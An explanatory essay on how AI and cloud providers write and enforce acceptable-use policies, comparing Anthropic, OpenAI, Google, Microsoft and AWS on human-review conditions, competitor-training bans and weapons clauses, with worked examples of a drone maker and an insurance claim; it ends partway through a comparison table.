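# How AI and Cloud Providers Decide Which Customers and Uses to Allow

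## What an acceptable-use policy is and who applies it

Companies that sell AI models, cloud services or computing power publish acceptable-use policies, also called usage policies, which list what customers may not do with these products. The policy is part of the contract between the provider and the customer. It names broad categories such as weapons, surveillance, fraud and harm to children, and the provider has to decide whether each customer's particular project falls into one of them.

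A drone maker might want to use a chatbot for payroll, for the software that keeps its aircraft level in wind, or for teaching an onboard camera to recognise targets. Most people would quickly decide whether to allow the first and third uses but hesitate over the second. The answer in each case depends on which company's policy applies, what that company can find out about the drone maker, and what it can do about a breach.

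### A list of prohibitions inside a contract

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. Klyman read the policies line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic named 69 of them, and the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, named 6. The gap is smaller than it looks, because all 30 developers also prohibited generating anything illegal, and that ban covers many uses that no policy lists individually.

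Developers publish other documents that resemble acceptable-use policies. A model card, released with a model, describes the model's intended uses, but a customer who uses it in other ways does not breach a contract by doing so. A model behaviour policy sets rules for the model's responses rather than for customers. Klyman notes that many developers train their models to answer politely without prohibiting users from generating rude text.

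An acceptable-use policy has more force because the customer has agreed to it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes the policy, and a person accepts them by using the service. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the company's usage policies into its agreement with business customers. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that most American courts require only reasonable notice, meaning a conspicuous link to the terms on the front page, and that many AI companies now meet this low standard. Customers do not have to understand the terms, and *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of six generative AI services from the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union, repeats the established finding that people understand such terms poorly. It adds that the terms give consumers some responsibilities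 that nobody could carry out without breaking the terms.

A provider seldom needs a court order to act against a customer who breaks its policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user, or to slow, limit, suspend or end the user's access, even if it only suspects a violation.

A customer can lose its cloud service over what its own users post. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gave the social network Parler about a day's notice and then cut it off over users' posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, citing a clause that gave a party in breach 30 days to fix the problem. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington relied on the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately, on notice, whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS had that right whenever the customer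 was in breach. Parler had promised to ensure that its users' content complied with AWS's policy, and it did not deny that some of the content broke it. The First Amendment did not help Parler because it restrains governments, not private companies. The judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. She was ruling only on Parler's likely chances, before either side had gathered evidence, but she read the contract as making a customer responsible for its users' posts, even if it has millions of users.

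In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, and they doubted that many such suits would succeed. A contract binds only the people who made it, so it doesn't cover a stranger who picks up a model's output after a customer posts it online. Terms are harder still to enforce for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer has no account to close. The licences for these models depend on copyright, but the parameters may not be copyrightable, and people re-upload the files with the terms altered or missing.

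An open-weight developer's policy still has some value. Klyman expects companies to comply out of legal caution, and this presumably applies to a drone manufacturer too. But most of an acceptable-use policy's practical force comes from the provider's ability to withdraw the service, and a developer that has given its model away can no longer do that.

Governments have mostly left companies to enforce their own acceptable-use policies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models. But Klyman reads the Act as not requiring developers to enforce those policies or to forbid any particular use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further and require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

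### From the chip to the user

The drone maker may never deal with the company that built the model. A cloud company rents out the chips in a data centre, and often owns them too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls firms that supply computing power in this way "compute providers". A model developer uses that computing power to train and run its model. An intermediary, such as a reseller, a cloud marketplace or a firm that builds the model into its own product, passes the model on to the end user. One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, rents out computing power, develops its own models and distributes those of Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and others.

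Each company in the chain may have its own policy, and the policies do not match. Klyman compared developers' policies in pairs across the 127 categories, counting two policies as agreeing on a category if both named the use or both left it out. Anthropic's policy agreed with that of each other developer on Amazon's platform, including Amazon, in fewer than 60% of categories. A cloud company selling all these models would have to enforce several policies at once or apply the strictest rule on each subject to every model. In 2024 Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies were using the available tools to filter requests on developers' behalf.

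Providers try to apply their rules to people who may have no contract with them by passing obligations through the companies in between. Anthropic applies its policy to people who reach its model, Claude, through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products that use Claude. Its *K12 Terms*, written for schools, cover both the customer and its users. xAI requires its customers to put an acceptable-use policy into their agreements with their own end users. Databricks, a data-platform company, includes a copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its documentation.

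Obligations pass from one company to the next more easily than information does. According to Heim and colleagues, a compute provider already collects names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. It knows which chips a customer ordered and for how many hours, and it can measure power consumption and network traffic. From these it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computation the work used. It does not normally see the customer's code or data, because the systems are designed to prevent this, so it might struggle to tell payroll processing from target recognition. It can easily close an account, but in 2024 it could not cut off one particular model without inspecting material that the customer expects to stay private.

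A developer that runs its own model is better placed to read prompts and replies. Henderson and Lemley point out that this means examining potentially confidential material, and that in 2024 nobody outside the companies knew how much of this reading they did. When a request comes through someone else's product, the developer may see the prompt without knowing who wrote it, while the product's provider is more likely to know the user.

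*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a survey of the parties to AI supply chains, notes that users often can see little of what is upstream of them. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots built on its model to disclose that they are AI, but doesn't require them to name Anthropic or Claude. An engineer at the drone company could therefore break a policy written by a firm whose name doesn't appear on the screen.

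### Terms for sorting the cases

A use restriction limits what any customer may do with the service. For example, Anthropic forbids everyone to train other AI models on Claude's output without permission. A customer restriction limits who may use the service for any purpose, as when Alibaba Cloud's licence for its Qwen-VL model restricted firms with more than 100 million users.

The same conduct can break both kinds of rule. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data, in more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's terms prohibited such harvesting and were also meant to keep anyone in China from using the chatbot, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A provider can show harvesting by studying the accounts' requests, but to show that a user was in China it has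 to find out who the user was and where.

Anthropic's policy does not exclude any industry, so making drones does not by itself disqualify a customer. In practice, though, restricting a use can be much like excluding a customer, because a firm that makes only weapons has limited use for a model if the policy prohibits weapons work.

A rule specifies in advance what is required or forbidden. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, forbade customers to post its model's text automatically anywhere that more than 100 people might see it, and applying that rule takes little more than counting potential viewers. A standard leaves whoever applies it to decide what it requires. Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the model's recommendations in areas such as medicine and credit before anyone relies on them, so someone has to judge whether a given review was meaningful.

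A norm is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model barred uses related to operating heavy machinery but did not define the term. Klyman argues that the policy therefore plausibly covered a robotics company using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. A single norm can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. AI21's limit, taken alone, would block a harmless weather bulletin sent to 200 but allow a malicious rumour posted automatically to a group of 90.

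Dual use means having both legitimate and harmful applications. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to an honest one, so a safeguard can't tell them apart by their text. Flight-control code is also dual use because it can steer an aircraft carrying either a camera or an explosive.

### Four decisions

Providers make four separate decisions under these policies, and it is easy to run them together.

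The first decision is whether to accept a customer, which depends on who the customer is. Under OpenAI's *Education Terms*, the company may refuse a teacher account if it cannot verify that the applicant works at the school. This check does not cover how the teacher plans to use the account.

Providers decide whether to approve a project based on what the customer plans to do. Ordinary customers rarely need this approval, which is for those who want more than the standard terms allow. Anthropic takes applications from users in cybersecurity and the life sciences for access with adjusted safeguards, and it may write different use restrictions into contracts with certain government customers. Klyman raises the possibility that developers also negotiate custom contracts with weapons manufacturers. If they do, outsiders can learn little from the published policy about what a particular manufacturer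 may do.

Blocking a single request is mostly done by software, which must process the text very quickly. Anthropic tells users that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Getting an answer doesn't mean the use is allowed, either. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even where the developers' own terms restricted such uses. If the chatbot helps the drone company's engineer with target recognition, the company may still be in breach of the provider's terms.

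A provider ends an account because of what the customer has done, or what the provider believes it has done. This stops everything the customer uses the service for, including uses that broke no rule. If the drone manufacturer lost its account, its payroll would stop along with whatever caused the complaint. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo, a company with 60 employees, lost all access to Claude after a message that cited the usage policy but didn't identify the rule it had broken.

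The drone manufacturer could meet these decisions in almost any combination. It might pass an identity check as a lawful business and never submit a project for approval. The software might block a harmless question about batteries, and the manufacturer might later lose its account because one engineer experimented with targeting. These decisions may also fall to different companies in the chain. The cloud company hosting the software can use records it already keeps to check who the customer is and close the account, but it would have to look inside the customer's data to block the engineer's request.

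## How published policies turn a principle into a rule

Most acceptable-use policies start from the aim of preventing harm, but that aim alone is little help to an employee deciding whether the drone maker may go ahead. Microsoft comes closest to turning that aim into a rule without narrowing it. Its *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (version 2.0, April 2025) forbids customers to use the company's AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, this would stop a newspaper from using the service to research a story that ruins a dishonest company, and a bank from using it to write to people who are behind on their loans. Microsoft presumably doesn't read the rule that way, but the wording gives reviewers no narrower meaning to apply. The code's 20 other usage restrictions are more useful because most of them describe particular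 acts.

Policy writers make an aim like this usable by listing forbidden acts and the exceptions. They also allow some uses under certain conditions, require approval for others, and keep some discretion for cases they did not foresee.

### Lists of forbidden acts

The version of Anthropic's Usage Policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 has 15 sections of prohibitions for all users. Each has a heading that works as a standard, such as "Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure", and a list of items that work almost as rules, such as bans on disrupting a water treatment plant or getting into an election system without authorisation. The words "this includes" introduce every list, so a reviewer who finds no matching item can still apply the heading.

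OpenAI revised its Usage Policies on 21 October 2026, with effect from 20 November. Its lists are terser, grouped under aims such as "Protect people" and "Empower people", and many entries are just phrases like "real money gambling". A betting site that uses ChatGPT to set odds is plainly using it for gambling, and a casino that uses it to plan staff shifts probably isn't. The phrase doesn't make clear whether using it to write a betting site's welcome emails counts as gambling use.

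OpenAI and Anthropic have diverged on political campaigning. OpenAI lists campaigning and lobbying among the uses it does not allow. Its wording, "any use for" campaigning, suggests that even honest leaflets are banned, though a campaign might argue otherwise because the list follows a sentence about manipulation and deception. In June 2024 Anthropic had a similar ban on promoting any candidate, party or issue. Users complained that it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), and the company narrowed it to uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the 2026 revision then dropped the ban on using voters' personal data to target them.

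A volunteer drafting an honest campaign leaflet may therefore use Claude but, as OpenAI's policy is worded, not ChatGPT. OpenAI's reviewer only has to recognise a campaign leaflet, while Anthropic's has to decide whether it misleads, which takes longer and will sometimes lead to mistakes.

Anthropic has made the same change elsewhere. Its 2024 policy named payday loans and multi-level marketing. The current policy names neither, but bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, and gives predatory lending and pyramid schemes as examples. A payday lender that is open about its charges has a better case for being allowed than it had two years ago. Rijo concludes that, for marketing and media firms, the policy now focuses more on deception and less on specific business models.

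Some prohibitions depend on the user's purpose. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to claim that a human alone created generated content, but only if they do so "in order to deceive". A teacher who passes off an AI poem as a person's to see whether the class can tell does briefly deceive the class, so Google would probably need its separate exception for education to allow this. Anthropic's new ban on cruelty towards its own models instead covers only cruelty that is "sustained and needless", which excludes a single outburst and abuse by a tester who has a reason for it.

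Companies base many of these items on events or legislation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes a new section on deceptive campaigns to misuse the company had seen by state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms, which had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section clearly covers both commercial deception, such as a shop's fake reviews, and government deception, such as a fake newspaper.

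Microsoft designed the structure and phrasing of its code partly to fit laws such as the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's ban on inferring people's emotions at work or in school, with its exception for medical and safety reasons, closely follows a prohibition in that Act. In China the government supplies some of the wording. Klyman found in 2024 that DeepSeek and Baidu forbade content "subverting state power" or damaging the honour of the state, in language taken directly from official requirements that listed 31 risks for developers to prohibit. These phrases are as open to interpretation as Microsoft's ban on harm, but the government, rather than the company, makes the final decision on what they mean.

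### What Klyman counted

In a 2024 survey that gives a baseline for these lists, Klyman found 127 distinct prohibited uses in the policies of 30 developers. He first listed every use that any policy prohibited, ignoring differences of verb, so that "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" became simply "spam". He then compared every line of the policies with the finished list and counted a policy as naming a use only if the language was nearly identical. The resulting grid has a column for each developer and a row for each use, with a one where the policy named the use and a zero where it did not.

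The policies named misinformation and harassment most often, with 26 naming each. Only 21 named child abuse material, 9 political content, 8 medical advice, 7 weapons and 7 surveillance. Because more developers named misinformation than child abuse material, Klyman suggests that some may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. The count is weak evidence for this because all 30 policies banned illegal content. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so a company's lawyers may have seen no need to name it.

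Developers that released their models' weights named 24.5 prohibited uses on average, compared with 20 for those that didn't. Meta named 44 and Mistral, a French developer, named 38. One of Klyman's explanations is that a long list puts little burden on these developers because they often can't enforce it against individual users. He also points out that many reuse standard licences with long lists, and that the average excludes open developers with no policy.

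A company could restrict the use of its hosted service but not of the model weights it released. Mistral had 38 prohibitions for its hosted service, but it released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B under a licence with no use restrictions. xAI also released the weights of Grok-1 without use restrictions, although it now sets terms for businesses that buy access to its models.

Some of these results are now out of date. In April 2024 only four developers (Character.AI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral) named content that promotes eating disorders, and now Anthropic and OpenAI do too. Anthropic was one of the nine that restricted political content, but it has since loosened those restrictions. Much of Anthropic's work on its policy since 2024 has also gone into exclusions and conditions, which a grid of ones and zeros would not show.

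### Exclusions

An exclusion permits something that resembles a forbidden act. Anthropic bans searching a computer system for weaknesses without the owner's authorisation, and states that the ban does not cover security testing the owner has agreed to. A reviewer might struggle to judge whether a hacking tool will do harm, but can ask to see the owner's written permission. Anthropic's ban on impersonation also does not cover parody, satire or fiction that the user clearly discloses as such.

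Google words its exceptions more loosely. It may make them on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. That last ground requires the reviewer to weigh benefit against harm, which a list of forbidden acts is supposed to make unnecessary. Google's wording is also less useful to customers, because it says only that Google "may" make an exception, whereas a satirist can check for herself whether she has met Anthropic's condition.

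Some of Microsoft's exclusions are exact. Customers may not use its services to infer sensitive traits such as race or gender, but age range, hair colour and the position of the mouth do not count as sensitive. A separate item bans inferring emotions from facial expressions. A photo app may therefore record that someone is smiling, but may not infer that the person is happy. Reviewers can apply this boundary easily, but it is harder to say what it protects, since anyone who reads that the person is smiling will infer that they are happy.

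### Conditions

Providers allow many risky uses only if a person checks the model's output. Anthropic requires this for recommendations in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing and insurance. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence where the law demands one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The review must happen before the advice reaches the person it concerns or the decision takes effect, and that person must be told that AI produced the recommendation.

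The areas used to be much wider. In June 2024 they covered any product "related to" legal interpretation or insurance claims processing, as well as automatically published journalism. In 2025 Anthropic limited the conditions to consumer-facing uses. The current text lists specific decisions about individuals, such as setting a credit limit or ranking applicants for a flat, and no longer includes journalism.

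In 2026 Anthropic added conditions for machines that could apply to the drone maker. If Claude steers the company's aircraft where people may be present, and nobody approves each command, a qualified person must be able to watch the aircraft and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, which for an aircraft can hardly mean cutting the motors. Something other than the model must enforce the limits on speed and operating area. These conditions don't apply if Claude only writes the software that keeps the aircraft level and a qualified engineer reviews the code before it runs, though the ban on weapons work applies in both cases.

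### One insurance claim under two policies

Suppose an insurer wants a model to settle claims on home policies, and a customer claims $4,000 for damage from a burst pipe.

Anthropic treats deciding an insurance claim as a high-risk recommendation, which normally requires human review. But where the law permits, it waives the review for certain recommendations that are "wholly favorable" to the individual, including paying a claim. If Claude recommends paying the $4,000, the insurer's software can send the money without anyone reviewing the case. If Claude recommends $3,200 because the carpet was old, a qualified person has to review the case first, since Anthropic states that a reduced amount is not wholly favorable. The waiver covers only the review, so the customer should apparently still learn that AI was involved.

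A deductible makes this harder. If the customer has agreed to bear the first $500 of any loss, a payment of $3,500 is less than she claimed but all she is owed, and Anthropic does not say whether a "reduced amount" means less than the amount claimed or less than the amount owed. The insurer could also rely on another exclusion, for applying a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgment about the individual, since subtracting $500 takes no judgment. Together the two provisions probably allow the payment, though a claims manager might want a lawyer to confirm it.

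OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. It uses "high-stakes" for actions that materially affect someone's safety, rights or other important interests, including access to essential services. Gaining or losing $4,000 would matter to most people. OpenAI states no waiver for favourable decisions, so the rule as written requires someone to review the full payment as well as the reduced one. The insurer might reply that paying a claim exactly as the customer asked is not a high-stakes action, which would be a good argument for a $40 claim. OpenAI's rule covers more claims than Anthropic's, but its standard for each review is lower because the reviewer doesn't need any particular qualification.

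If the purpose of review is to protect the claimant, a rule that requires review of full payments covers more than it needs to, because a mistaken payment costs the insurer money but doesn't harm the claimant. Anthropic's 2024 policy had this fault. It treated all claims processing as high-risk and made no exception for decisions in the claimant's favour.

Under the waiver, though, the insurer's reviewers would mostly see cases in which the model had already recommended paying less, and they might start approving those recommendations routinely. Anthropic relies on its requirement that a person "meaningfully review" each one to prevent that.

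The other large providers would treat the burst pipe claim differently. Google bans automated decisions without human supervision only where they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights", so it would allow the full payment to be made without supervision, but probably not the reduced one. Microsoft requires appropriate human oversight of any application that may have a consequential impact on someone's financial position. That covers both payments, but the requirement applies to the application as a whole, so an insurer might meet it by checking a sample.

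AWS tells customers to evaluate the risks and put appropriate human oversight in place when they make consequential decisions, which it describes as those that affect a person's fundamental rights, health or safety. Its examples include medical diagnosis and access to housing. A decision on an insurance claim for surgery would almost certainly qualify, though one on a claim for a carpet might not.

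### From approving applications to monitoring them

An insurer can meet all these conditions without telling the provider about its project. OpenAI used to want customers to tell it about their projects first. The changelog at the end of its policy records that in March 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements, two weeks after clarifying that it would not permit tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts. In November 2021 it was still revising its lists of uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed.

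OpenAI then loosened the process in two steps. In October 2022 it still required developers to submit their applications for review, but let them go ahead without waiting for an answer as long as they complied with its policies. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register applications and said it would monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

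Reviewing each application delayed harmless projects along with harmful ones, and the reviewers had only the developer's description to judge by. Monitoring lets harmless projects start at once and shows OpenAI what customers actually do, but OpenAI learns of a harmful project only after it has begun, if at all.

OpenAI also merged its rules, combining separate policies on use cases and content in February 2023 and adopting one set for all its products in October 2025. A single policy is easier to find, but its short phrases have to cover both a teenager using a chatbot and an insurer running a claims system.

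Companies write their own changelogs and often describe revisions as clarifications, so a customer who wants to know whether a project is still allowed has to compare the old text with the new one. OpenAI's entry for January 2024 mentions clearer and more service-specific guidance, but Klyman cites reports that the same revision deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also describes the changes to its rules on high-stakes uses and on training other models as clarifications. Anthropic describes most of its 2026 changes the same way, although that revision also made suspicion of a violation enough for the company to act. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* goes further, saying that the redraft introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement.

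A provider may still require advance approval for customers and services it considers especially risky. OpenAI now requires it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for "model-access intermediaries", meaning services that give other people direct access to its models. This last category includes a website that sells such access, but not a travel app that uses a model to write itineraries. An app whose chat window will answer anything the user types is harder to classify.

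OpenAI may also grant a named partner an exception to some of its restrictions. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards that apply and the partner's commitments to comply. The exception covers only that partner and use, under those conditions.

Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* limited the whole service to business customers and partners that had registered and been approved. The 2025 code keeps the registration requirement for a category called "limited access services". AWS customers agree to explain their intended uses if AWS asks, so a drone maker could start work without telling AWS but might have to explain it later.

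### Discretion and sanctions

Providers keep some freedom to act outside their lists, however long those are. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", even if the customer has broken no rule. Microsoft reserves the right to expand its content requirements to address specific harms. The bans on illegal content that Klyman found in all 30 policies are also flexible, because what they cover changes with the law.

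The companies also differ in how sure they have to be before they act. Until November 2026, Anthropic's policy provided for sanctions if the company "learned" of a violation, but now it only has to suspect one, as Rijo pointed out. The same revision added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use, though Anthropic could still close an account over a suspected first violation. Microsoft can withdraw access from customers it "deems" to have broken the code. According to a help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation and may restrict their accounts if they repeat it, so a first violation may bring only a notice.

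| Provider | Form of the norm | Exclusions | Prior approval | Sanctions | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 headed prohibitions with examples; detailed conditions for high-risk uses | Written into particular sections, with a further list for high-risk uses | For training models on outputs, bypassing safeguards, and adjusted safeguards in some fields | Warning, slowing, limits, suspension or termination, on suspicion | None mentioned in the enforcement paragraph |
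| OpenAI | Short entries grouped under aims; human review of high-stakes actions | A few within entries; others case by case | For national security, intelligence and police uses, and for model-access intermediaries | Loss of access or other penalties | Yes |
| Google | Four headed prohibitions with examples | Education, documentary, science, art or public benefit, at Google's discretion | None in the policy | Notice, then possible restrictions for repeated violations | Yes, for account restrictions |
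| Microsoft | Open ban on harm, 20 further restrictions, and duties for customers' applications | Exact definitions in some items; testing and building safety systems | For limited access services | Loss of access at Microsoft's sole discretion | None mentioned in the code |

A customer using another company's model through a cloud provider may have to satisfy more than one of these policies. Under Microsoft's contract notes, for instance, its code of conduct still applies to models it does not provide.

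### Clauses that protect the provider

Some prohibitions protect the provider's business more than the public. Anthropic bans evading payment and reselling Claude through consumer subscriptions. Bans on helping competitors are far more common. In Klyman's survey of 30 developers, six, including Anthropic and Meta, forbade customers to train other models on their models' output, and another 16 forbade them to build a competing service. The remaining eight, including Mistral, had no explicit ban on training. Only seven of the 30 developers named weapons, compared with the 22 that restricted competitors.

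OpenAI greatly expanded its version in the 2026 revision. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to produce training material for models intended as alternatives to its own. The ban covers writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers and filtering data. It applies even if the customer is working for somebody else and never trains the model. Research, benchmarking and product development are still allowed within these limits.

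OpenAI justifies the clause on safety grounds, saying that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But the clause bars a competitor whose model has excellent safeguards, and it doesn't cover a dangerous specialist model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products. The clause is much better suited to holding off competitors than to safety, though the two purposes overlap because a model capable enough to be dangerous will often be capable enough to compete.

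Anthropic's ban is shorter than OpenAI's and in one respect wider, because it forbids using outputs to train "an AI model" without prior authorisation. Suppose a hospital has a chatbot sort 10,000 old emails into urgent and routine, then trains a small program on the results to sort new ones. Under Anthropic's ban the hospital needs permission, even though its program is harmless and competes with nobody. OpenAI's clause covers only alternatives and substitutes. The program doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but OpenAI could call it a substitute for a service if the hospital built it to avoid paying OpenAI to sort its email.

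Restrictions on safety testing also serve more than one purpose. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone deliberately gets its models to produce harmful output. These clauses keep people from passing off misuse as testing, but they also let a company keep out researchers whose findings it might not welcome. Klyman cites research that found no comprehensive exemption for researchers at any of seven major developers. Microsoft is somewhat more permissive. Customers who follow its penetration testing rules may generate otherwise forbidden content to test its generative AI services, but they may use the harmful results only for internal evaluation and reporting. A researcher could report a serious flaw but could not include the harmful output in a published paper.

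## What counts as a weapons use

Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit weapons work, but a drone maker could keep to one company's ban and still break the other's.

OpenAI prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use" and says this includes conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It doesn't define "development", "procurement" or "use". Anthropic's weapons clause has six items. The first covers developing, producing, designing or testing weapons and other systems meant to deliver "lethal or destructive force", including retrofitted hardware. The second covers software and components for testing or operating weapons, and names targeting, engagement (the attack itself) and fire control (aiming a weapon and timing its shot). The third covers putting weapons on drones and developing "weapons delivery systems". The other three cover illegal trade, explosive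 devices, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic bans acquiring explosive devices and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons outright. It bans buying and selling other weapons, including guns, only where the trade is illegal or evades controls such as export licences. OpenAI's ban on procurement has no such limit, so a licensed gun shop may apparently use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to order stock. OpenAI's ban on "use" is also broad enough to cover a hunter who asks how wind affects a long shot. OpenAI presumably doesn't close accounts over questions like that, but the clause makes no exception for them.

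Google once defined weapons uses more narrowly. Fortune (2018) lists four areas in which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would not develop or deploy AI. One was weapons, along with anything else whose main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This promise applied to Google's own conduct and did not bind its customers. A drone that only rams other drones would arguably have fallen outside Google's definition, because its purpose is to destroy machines. Anthropic's phrase "destructive force" covers such a drone, and OpenAI's clause covers it if it is a weapon, which would be hard to dispute. Microsoft's ban on inflicting harm, taken literally, covers any working weapon, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to judge one part of a weapon.

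Most of the difficult cases concern parts of a weapons project. Suppose the drone maker sells farmers a survey drone and sells an army an armed version of the same aircraft, which drops a small bomb and flies home. The company has an ordinary account and wants a model's help with six tasks for the armed version: payroll for the staff who build it, ordering parts, flight stabilisation, voice commands, target recognition and fire control. A reviewer could judge these tasks by who the customer is, whether the weapon is for attack or defence, what each component does, or how close it comes to the use of force.

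### The customer and the weapon's purpose

Refusing all arms makers would be the simplest policy to apply. A company can describe a targeting project as something else, but it can't easily hide what it sells. A cloud provider that doesn't see its customers' code may have little other evidence of how they use its service. A provider that wants no part in arms making also has a principled reason to refuse an arms maker even payroll software, because the company can spend the money it saves on making bombs.

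But this test would also stop the company from using a model to improve its survey drone, and it would miss people outside the arms industry who make weapons. Someone who straps a grenade to a shop-bought quadcopter has no weapons catalogue for a provider to find. Anthropic's policy covers that person through its ban on retrofitted hardware, and it leaves arms companies free to use Claude for other things. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which govern its work with governments, take the customer's identity into account only as a first step, and a government that qualifies as a partner is still barred from uses that the principles rule out.

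A reviewer might instead ask whether the weapon is for attack or defence. Most people see a moral difference between firing a missile at a city and shooting one down, and the US military makes some allowance for it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It waives this review for some systems that intercept attacks on a staffed base or a crewed ship, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous critics of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, also accepts that some missile defences for navy ships should be fully autonomous.

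Offensive and defensive uses are hard to separate because an interceptor that protects a base from missiles can also protect an armoured column invading a neighbour. OpenAI rejects the distinction in its principles for roughly this reason, saying that the same capability may count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, is more suspicious. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she advises readers to pay attention whenever a company says that its technology isn't for "offensive" purposes. Her example is Google, which in 2018 called the object-detection software it supplied for Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, "non-offensive". Detecting an object in an image does no harm by itself, but an air force may use the software to find targets to bomb.

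The directive's waiver avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on more than the word "defence". An official can check whether a system fires only at objects, whether anyone supervises it and whether there are people on the ship. An AI company would struggle to check most of this from prompts.

Each test allows either all six of the drone maker's projects or none of them, because the customer and the armed drone's purpose are the same whether the model calculates wages or aims the bomb.

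### What the component does and how close it is to force

Anthropic's clause relies mainly on function. Its phrase "weapons functionalities of weapons systems" implies that weapons systems also have non-weapons functions. An engineer can often apply this test by reading the code, without guessing at motives. It clearly allows payroll software and forbids fire control software. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction for whole vehicles by excluding unarmed ones.

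Target recognition is hard to classify because software that picks out a person in rubble for a rescue team may be nearly identical to software that picks out a soldier for a bomb. The difference lies in what the rest of the machine does with the result. Classifying flight stabilisation also depends on the rest of the machine. On the company's armed drone, the bomb is the weapon and the aircraft carries it, so keeping the aircraft level is arguably not a weapons function, although "weapons delivery systems" is a fair description of the aircraft. If the company instead made a one-way drone that explodes on impact, the aircraft itself would be the weapon and the stabilisation code would be software for operating it, even though the code might be identical in both aircraft.

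A provider that judges a component by its distance from the use of force doesn't have to sort functions into two kinds, and it can apply more scrutiny the closer a project gets. This approach also fits how people usually assign responsibility, since few would blame a payroll clerk for an air strike as much as the person who aimed the bomb. OpenAI's principles list "proximity to the use of force" among the factors to consider when reviewing a system intended for targeting.

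A component can be many steps removed from an explosion and still do much to cause it. A planning tool might draft a list of 200 targets on Monday for strikes on Friday. Several people and machines would be involved between the list and the bombing, but the tool would still have done much to determine who dies. Software that opens a latch when the pilot presses a button is one step from the explosion but has no effect on the choice of target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on parts of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, that come before and after a weapon is aimed and fired.

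Counting steps is therefore a poor way to measure proximity. OpenAI's principles also require reviewers to consider the system's role in the targeting process and whether people can effectively manage it, and under those two factors the planning tool would count as a weapons use. But applying them takes more judgment than counting steps, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

### The six projects under two clauses

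The table shows how these two tests and the two companies' standard clauses apply to the armed drone. Where the wording is unclear, it gives the more likely reading.

| Project | What the component does | Distance from force | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Calculates wages | Remote | Allowed | Probably allowed |
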